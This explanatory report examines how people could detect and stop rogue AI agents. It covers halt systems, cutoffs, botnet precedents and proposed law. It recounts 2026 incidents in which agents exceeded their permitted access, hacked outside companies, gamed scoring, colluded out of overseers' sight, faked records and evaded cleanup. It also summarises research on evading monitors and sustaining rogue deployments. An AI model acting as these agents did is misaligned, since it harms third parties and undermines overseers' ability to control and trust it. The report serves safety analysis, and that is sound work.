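Nobody tried to remove the copies in the replication tests. Outside a laboratory, a running AI system depends on a series of companies and people, and each can stop it in a different way. The table lists them roughly from the least drastic intervention to the most drastic. The times start when someone has identified the system and decided to act, and all except OpenAI's 35 seconds are rough estimates.

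| Who can act | Who decides | How fast it works | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its staff or automatic monitors | 35 seconds for research jobs at OpenAI | Its own research, or every customer's service if it withdraws a public model |
| Company serving the model | Its staff, under its terms of service | Seconds to minutes for one account | The account holder's other work |
| Cloud host | Its abuse team, or a court | Minutes to days | Other programs on the same account |
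| Payment firms | Banks, card companies and issuers of digital currencies | When the next bill is due | Honest customers whose payments look similar |
| Internet providers | The provider, a regulator or a court | Minutes to days | Everyone else on the same connection |
| Owners of infected devices | Each owner separately | Months to years for a whole population | The device, if nobody can clean it |
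| Governments, by cutting networks or power | National leaders | Hours | Payments, hospitals and most of the economy |

### Developers and hosts

OpenAI announced a central halt system in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks the jobs that run models on the company's research computers, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and blocks the request. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions.

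If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that Control Room covers. A model therefore couldn't keep its job running just by disabling the system. But a fault in Control Room can also halt OpenAI's frontier research. The company has separate arrangements for taking a model down from its public services.

A large group of agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. If 1,000 agents each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would produce 3.5 million tokens. Control Room refuses requests to the model, so a program that an agent had already started on an outside machine could keep running. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem, and apply only if the system works. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an automatic shutdown failed and a research model ran for another two and a half hours until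 someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Developers can also stop much more than one job. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended some of its training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned runs on hold after the two weeks ended. A developer loses time during such a pause while its competitors keep working, so it has a reason to keep the pause short.

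These controls are probably enough while a system stays on its developer's machines. METR assessed agents inside AI companies and concluded that a rogue deployment there would likely fail if the company actively investigated it or shut it down, according to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*. But a developer can't switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's machines.

The company serving a hosted model can close an agent's account, but many companies serve the same open-weight models. Unless they share information about customers they have refused, the agent can move to another company.

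A cloud host can shut down a rented server whatever is running on it, but it has to know which one to shut down. Hosts don't normally inspect what their customers run, so they often learn about abuse from outside complaints. They also have to believe a complaint before acting on it, because a host that disconnects an honest business may lose the customer and have to pay compensation.

### Money, networks and infected devices

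A few payment firms can sometimes cut off an online operation's income. Kirill Levchenko and co-authors bought goods advertised in spam and reported in 2011 that three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Closing a few merchant accounts could do more damage to the spammers than closing thousands of websites. An AI agent that sold things through ordinary banks would have the same weakness. If the agent used cryptocurrency, cutting off its income would be harder but sometimes still possible. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them in a particular wallet, but no company can do that to Bitcoin.

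Internet providers can disconnect an entire hosting company that ignores complaints. In November 2008, two providers cut off McColo, a Californian company whose customers ran several large botnets (networks of infected computers under one controller). Spam worldwide fell by more than half within a day, but it returned to its old level about four months later because the computers were still infected and the spammers found other hosts.

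Getting copies off infected devices is slower. The owners are often households that don't know anything is wrong, and each one has to act separately. Police can sometimes remove the copies for them. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted a program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. This was possible because PlugX included a command to delete itself, which the builders of an AI agent might leave out.

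### Cutting off a country

Governments can order much broader shutdowns. In January 2011, Egypt's government told internet providers to disconnect, and almost the whole country went offline within hours. Service returned after five days, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. A shutdown like this would cut AI copies off from each other, their customers and any remote model they used. A copy with its own weights could keep running on its machine and reconnect later.

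A power cut would stop some machines, but not necessarily the ones that matter most. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, homes lost electricity at once, while large data centres switched to diesel generators. So a deliberate blackout would stop an infected TV box sooner than a server full of data-centre chips. If the authorities knew which data centre to target, they would do far less damage by sending someone to turn off the server.

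*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines which options might remain if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers three: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and quickly, but complained to Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how they would work.

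Shutting down the internet globally would be much harder than shutting it down in Egypt was. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no one can switch them all off. The people trying to coordinate the response would also lose their communications. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the power grid and hospital equipment along with the AI system's servers, so it would make sense only if the alternative were worse.

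### A legal duty to have an off switch

Most of these interventions depend on companies that are able and willing to act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, quotes a supporter who argues that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a law in July 2026. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off individual users and shut down the whole system.

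The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to do any of these things after a serious incident. Unintended behaviour that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage would qualify, as would an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, even if nobody was harmed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $20 billion a year from its models, or about $55 million a day, it could pay the fine and still keep most of that revenue.

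TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that an order could disrupt businesses that use the models. The bill would partly address this by having the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure and by allowing partial measures, such as slowing a model down or moving essential work to an earlier version.

The duty would apply only to companies that offer such models as a service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would cover only models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. There might be no such company for an open-weight model on a captured machine. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But if the model had already copied them elsewhere, shutting down the developer's service would not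 stop the copy. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What botnet clean-ups achieved

Ordinary malware is the best available evidence on how well people remove unwanted programs from machines worldwide. The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it first used. Estimates of its peak size go as high as 15 million computers. Each day, the copies checked a new list of web addresses, initially 250, for instructions. In February 2009, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a group to register or block these addresses before Conficker's owners could use them. The owners then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had to get help from the managers of more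 than 100 national domains.

The group largely succeeded in cutting the owners off, but it didn't remove the worm from people's computers. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and co-authors at Delft University of Technology still found about a million infected machines, and national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. If the peak was ten million, the population halved about every 22 months. That would be much too slow to contain the copies in the earlier worked example, which would multiply unless people removed them within 5.8 days on average.

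Police had more success with Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware. It first appeared in 2014, and in January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers after an investigation of about two years. Emotet had infected some 1.6 million computers in the previous ten months. The police used the servers to send out an update that made the program delete itself that April, so they didn't have to reach each owner. But they had not caught everyone who had the code. Emotet came back in November 2021 with help from another botnet that installed it on new machines, and within a few months it had infected about 130,000 of them.

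Botnets made of Android TV boxes have been harder to clean up, because many of the boxes leave the factory already infected. A factory reset doesn't help, so the owner may have to throw the box away. In October 2023, the security company Human described a botnet called BADBOX with about 74,000 devices. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency had internet providers cut off about 30,000 infected devices from their controllers, but within days another company counted more than 190,000 worldwide. Google and its partners disrupted a successor with over a million devices in March 2025. That July, Google sued the operators and put the total at more than ten million. The companies counted in different ways, so the botnet may have grown less than it appears from these numbers, but there is no sign in them that it was close to disappearing.

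### Where AI systems differ from botnets

In all three cases, responders relied on cutting copies off from the people who gave them orders. A Conficker copy without orders did little except try to spread. An AI agent that made its own plans could keep working without orders, so seizing a command server might achieve nothing. There might also be no fixed set of flaws to patch, as with the Toronto worm, and police would have nobody to arrest if no human ran the agent.

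Responders would have some advantages besides the slower growth of AI populations. The Conficker worm could run on almost any Windows computer, but a capable AI model normally needs expensive chips, whose owners are more likely to notice when somebody else is using them.

The malware record may also understate how fast people could remove an AI system in an emergency. Conficker did little damage for its size, and many of the people who fought it were volunteers. Most owners of infected TV boxes notice no harm, so they have little reason to remove the malware. Governments would presumably spend much more, and accept more disruption, to remove a system that was killing people.

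### The dispute over hidden clusters

METR was pessimistic about removal in its 2024 work on rogue replication. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. It judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden computing clusters if the agents running them had the skills of cybersecurity experts. Its researchers disagreed about how likely the least capable rogue agents were to reach the danger threshold of 10,000 H100s.

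AI safety researchers debated the same question online. Critics accepted that stopping agents from making money through crime would be hard, but thought stopping them from spending it on compute would be relatively easy, because purchases leave a trail. They also argued that agents become easier to detect as they do more work. Rogue agents would have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies, so they would struggle to keep up unless those companies slowed down. If governments could agree on a big slowdown, they could probably also agree to keep chips from rogue agents.

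Defenders replied that sellers often check very little. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. Even if some countries tightened their rules, others might not, and hacker networks have often survived determined efforts to shut them down. Another participant guessed that a serious attempt to slow AI development would be about 20% less likely to work if there were capable rogue agents.

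An operation's visibility depends heavily on its size. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average use of eight American homes. Ten thousand H100s would draw about 13 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 homes. If they were in one place, the power company would know about them. Larger models also need more servers per copy. One participant in the debate considered a model with ten terabytes of weights, which would need about 20 such servers to run one copy. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing for large models and large populations than for a few copies of a small model.

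The two sides were closer than they seemed. The participant who argued most fully that removal would be difficult didn't expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's chips, and thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply. This participant claimed only that getting rid of every agent might be very hard. The critics mostly argued that people could keep the population small, which is compatible with that claim. If both are right, people could limit the daily harm but not end it. People might live with a few surviving copies that sent spam, as they have lived with the Conficker worm, but not with a few that could design a pathogen.

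### Plans and exercises for an emergency

Even an effective intervention needs someone to order it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies had no common framework for responding to a loss of control. They didn't agree on which abilities could lead to one or what the best warning signs were, and they had no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. A company could therefore detect a problem and still not know whether to treat it as a software fault or call the government.

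Somani and colleagues also warned that ordinary security measures, such as firewalls and malware detection, might not be enough. Containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. They also recommended that governments share information, including where compute is located, and consider making incident reports compulsory.

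California has since made reporting compulsory. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A population of copies that doubled every four days would grow about 13-fold in 15 days, so the longer deadline is more useful for learning from an incident than for stopping one. The law also doesn't give the office power to order a shutdown.

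The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels that could help set the missing threshold. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, warning signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns of them. Level 4 adds widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a government that wanted to use the interventions in the table would have to start before then. The institute also ran two tabletop exercises, which it says revealed a gap in people's understanding of what a loss of control could lead to.

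RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and advised the President on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. One of the committee's main needs was to identify the attacker, because until then it could not know whether to confront a foreign government or call a cloud company.

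## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about correction

In October 2026 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, sorted the ways an AI agent can get out of control into four types. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's computer system, and breaks out when it leaves the restricted environment where its developer put it. In a full escape, it would run on machines its developer doesn't control. In infiltration from inside, it would use its place in the developer's own systems against the developer. Sourbut judged that agents had already broken in and broken out, but that no full escape or infiltration had happened. As of early December 2026, no public report describes a full escape. It is less clear whether infiltration has happened, because agents briefly had administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers in July.

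### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That access came at the end of the year's largest incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of models. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and using software flaws. In each, an agent has to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, from a target machine. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, with some of the usual safeguards off and no direct connection to the internet. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent.

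OpenAI's tests include 198 exercises that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents stuck on such exercises looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that could ruin their own results.

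Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how the scoring worked. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they generated.

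The agents' activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of their runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, but OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realized its agents were responsible on 20 July, after an alert about agents on its own systems led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials. The players in RAND's exercise also had difficulty working out who was attacking.

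People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the shared server to communicate and move through the network, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. The incident leaders did not realise how much the messages mattered, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. By 8 July, agents had a new message board. These events weaken premise 3, that people will notice harm, because people at OpenAI saw the behaviour three times without recognising what it could lead to.

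The reports describe no copy of a model that outlived the incident, but keys that the agents left behind still worked afterward. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these keys, used them to regain administrator access, and took control of a cluster of OpenAI's cloud machines. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On 29 July, nine days after the 20 July shutdowns, OpenAI found and stopped the one remaining version on its own computers.

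METR's account has gaps. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, and they relied on AI systems, which often made mistakes, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of what an agent did. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

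### Agents on the open web

A separate group of agents set up a message board on a public website. In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to answer a series of timed questions by looking things up online. OpenAI had tried to give them read-only internet access, but on 24 May they managed to write to a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

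The wiki's administrator started deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. This is a rare record of what an agent did while someone was trying to remove its work. The backup delayed the loss of that work but did not affect the people who controlled the agents' computers. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, except for a few on 1 and 2 July.

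The researchers behind collusion.wiki infer that OpenAI intervened. They could see only what the agents had posted, and the August reports on Hugging Face do not explicitly mention the wiki. If they are right, OpenAI stopped one unauthorised message board less than a week before 27 June, when its staff decided that another was no reason to stop a test. Many of the posts survive in the wiki's edit history, where they could help other agents cheat, although the posts can't run a model.

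On 18 June, while the wiki was busy, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into non-public parts of a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that it accessed patients' records.

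The government did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in mid-August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. By then there was presumably no running agent left to switch off. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and that the agency alerted Australia's cybersecurity authority on 15 September. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the intrusion. If the agent had still been active, the two organisations would have spent more than five weeks of that time passing on what OpenAI already knew.

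### Four incidents at Anthropic

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a Claude model received a fictional scenario and a flag to find, and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying damage. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

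The fourth model, an internal research model, broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic later reran it from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. A model stopping itself is useful when it happens, but people can't rely on it as a form of correction.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In these four cases, Anthropic saw no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. But Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,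 compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Other organisations had similar accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence (Fortune, 2026). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that models in these tests tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

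In early August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the year's incidents at level 2 (isolated incidents) on the institute's warning scale. The public did not yet know about the wiki, the Medicare portal or Anthropic's fourth case. Including those makes a reasonable argument for level 3 (consistent patterns).

### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

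Before any of the summer's incidents became public, METR had investigated how far rogue agents might get inside an AI company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust.

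The motive METR had in mind was to finish a task. Agents often have limited compute, and more of it would help them succeed or appear to succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes evidence that models will break rules to do this. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the model was told to use a particular AI service but found that the account had run out of credit, so it searched online for someone offering a free model and used that instead.

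David Rein studied opportunity by spending three weeks inside Anthropic, working out what a hostile Claude could do. He found that an agent could start cloud jobs outside the monitoring system, with enough compute for about one copy of a frontier model. Simple tricks could also fool the AI systems that watched for bad behaviour. But taking the weights of a model at Anthropic or OpenAI required approval from two people, and an agent would need to take many risky steps to achieve much. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch the agent within days, or weeks at most.

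Agents were bad at choosing those steps. Rein listed 16 effective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring and 16 ineffective ones, and the company's best internal models could barely tell which were effective. Some agents disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them more conspicuous. Agents also showed poor commercial judgement in one test. Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

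METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and planned a second assessment for late 2026. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this forecast. Agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and later agents regained administrator access with keys that others had left. But the agents' activity collapsed when their runs ended, and none of them had arranged for anyone or anything to keep them running.

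The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. Most of the evidence about monitoring comes from Anthropic, because it was the company that invited a red-teamer in.

### Eleven days without training

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was learning to search the web using an offline copy of it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The automatic shutdown failed. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training", 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, states that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

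OpenAI described the incident as less severe than earlier ones, but it permanently stopped the training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the incident. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, meaning its evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that proved false, OpenAI could not be sure that its other runs were safe.

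The training pause was OpenAI's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In July, the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways that earlier tests did not catch.

The September pause probably harmed OpenAI far more than the agent's visit to a chatbot harmed anyone. The company accepted this harm to guard against what the same gap might allow next time. But the decision was easier than many that premise 4 would require. OpenAI owned the research, ChatGPT stayed online, and few outsiders lost anything they relied on. A government that had to shut down a hospital network to remove an agent would face a much harder choice.

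### Whether these agents were "rogue"

Some writers object to calling any of these agents rogue. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word implies an independent decision to do something forbidden. According to Higgins, OpenAI gave its agents routine research tasks and failed to rule out hacking, and calling them rogue shifts the blame from the company to its software. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days.

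This is a fair description of Anthropic's incidents, where the tests called for an attack and the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well, because OpenAI had tried to block internet access, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. However, OpenAI's analysis supports a milder version of the objection. During training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The model's tendency to probe systems it wasn't supposed to touch then increased over one training run. On this evidence, the agents disobeyed their instructions by doing what their training had rewarded.

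The dispute matters for deciding who is responsible and how to prevent the next incident, but much less for whether people can stop a system. That depends on where the system runs, who controls the machines and whether there are copies elsewhere. Cutting the power to a server stops a program whether it is chasing a high score or hates people. The Conficker worm had no goals, yet years of clean-up campaigns failed to remove it.

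A system can be hard to detect even if it isn't trying to avoid correction, although one that was trying would have a reason to hide. In the cases METR saw, agents faked their records to fool the scoring program, not people, but the records could also have misled a person who relied on them. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

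### Money, machines and time

None of these agents paid for itself. Mythos 5 came closest to trying. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email service. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) describes an agent, being trained by a team affiliated with Alibaba, that produced network traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had prompted it to mine, and security alerts exposed the traffic. Mining could have turned the team's computing power into money, but there is no sign that the agent received or spent any.

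None of these agents hosted itself either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on its servers and relayed data through another company's rented cloud machine, but the model producing those commands stayed on OpenAI's computers. This falls well short of the copying that Palisade's agents managed in the laboratory. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, said an anonymous laboratory head had told him that the Hugging Face agents might have left instructions online telling other agents to spread those same instructions. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The company has shown in simulations that malicious text can make one agent pass the text on to the next, but it reported no effects outside the simulations.

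The table compares how long developers took to recognise six of the incidents with how long they then took to stop the agents. For the wiki, recognition means the first visit from an address linked to OpenAI.

| Incident | First unauthorised access | Time until the developer recognised it | Time from then until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | 28 days | About a day |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | About eight weeks | Already over |
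| Hugging Face | 11 July | Nine days | Already over |
| OpenAI's own cluster | 19 July | Within a day | Hours, then nine days to find the last version of the research model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | About seven months | Already over |
| OpenAI's web-search agent | 20 September | 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |

Detection usually took longer than shutdown, often by weeks. But in three of the six cases, the agents had finished before their developer knew about them, so nobody had to shut them down. These cases give little evidence of how hard it would be to stop a running agent. They ended mostly because the developer had given each agent a limited run, and a self-sustaining agent would have no such limit. If the agent in the Medicare portal had been able to copy itself every four days, as in the earlier worked example, there would have been about 16,000 copies by the time OpenAI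 noticed the first.

Unusually, most of the delay in the September incident came from the failed shutdown rather than from detection, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident and the alarm came quickly. The 35-second halt system OpenAI announced in November addresses that weakness. But the monitoring and the halt system work only while a model runs on OpenAI's computers. Anywhere else, detection would depend largely on the owners of the machines an agent entered. Hugging Face shut its intruders out within about two days, but the Australian government learned of its intrusion from OpenAI's email, and two companies that Claude models had broken into did not know until Anthropic told them.

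## Keeping chips, power and machines going without people

An agent that escaped from its developer's computers would eventually stop if people no longer repaired its machines or ran the power stations, and how soon would depend on what failed first.

### How long chips and power would last

Meta's 2024 account of training the Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips gives unusually detailed figures on chip failures. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. That is 220 failures in about 2,400 chip-years of use, an annual failure rate of roughly 9%.

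If nobody replaced failed chips and the rate stayed constant, a fleet of N₀ chips would shrink to

N(t) = N₀e^(−0.091t)

after t years, halving about every 7.6 years. A fleet at METR's danger threshold of 10,000 H100s would be down to about 6,300 after five years and 4,000 after ten. This may be too pessimistic about young chips, some of which work again after a restart, and too optimistic about old ones, which tend to fail more often.

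A server can become useless while most of its chips still work. The model with 400 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example needs six of a server's eight chips. At Meta's failure rate, half of all servers would have fewer than six working chips after a little over four years. A technician could combine the good chips from two broken servers, but software can't do that by itself.

Data centres may need less attention than they get. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a container and sank it off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years. The servers still relied on electricity cabled from the shore, but nobody could reach them for repairs. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft thought the dry nitrogen in the container helped, as did the absence of people knocking into things.

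Without people, the electricity would fail much sooner than the chips. A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small mismatches, but people deal with faults, arrange fuel deliveries and decide which power stations to run. The newspaper column The Straight Dope, with help from a power-industry engineer, estimated that most of the North American grid would be dark within a day if everyone walked away from it. This is an informed guess, since nobody has tested it. Some hydroelectric stations might run for weeks. A nuclear reactor has fuel for a year or more, but it normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid.

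Diesel generators would keep data centres going only briefly. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires 12 hours of fuel on site, and many data centres keep enough for two or three days. Most chips would therefore lose power years before they wore out. A server with its own solar panels and batteries might last a decade, but it could not add hardware.

Replacements come from long supply chains. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features on leading chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Utilities often wait two years or more for a large transformer. The mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply much of the world's purest quartz for chip-making. A hurricane halted them in September 2024, and people got them running again within weeks.

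### Closure

A stock of spares would postpone the problem. Keeping 10,000 H100s running for ten years would take about 9,100 replacements. To do without suppliers permanently, an AI system would have to control an industry that made its own parts.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. It would grow from a 100-ton "seed" using only local materials and established ways of processing them. The published proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), use the term "closure" for the question of whether such a system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

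The question came from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. He imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, checks each against the instructions on a memory tape, and joins the right ones together. When the duplicate is complete, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. The design is logically sound, but somebody has to supply the parts. The study group's extreme example was a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. An AI agent that copies its weights onto a captured server is in much the same position, because people have already built everything except the file.

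According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a self-replicating factory has to make all its components and the tools for making them, and it needs closure in energy and information as well as in matter. To prove that a plant had full closure, engineers would have to list every part, down to the screws and washers, and check that the plant could make each one.

Falling slightly short makes a large difference. Suppose a 100-tonne plant makes 95% of its own parts by mass. Each copy then needs 5 tonnes of imports, so a stock of 50 tonnes is enough for ten copies, and then growth stops. In general, a plant of mass M with closure c and a stock S can lead to

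n = S / [M(1 − c)]

copies. The table shows the result for the same plant and stock at different levels of closure.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Copies before the stock runs out | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 50 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 500 | 9.0 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports | No limit from imports |

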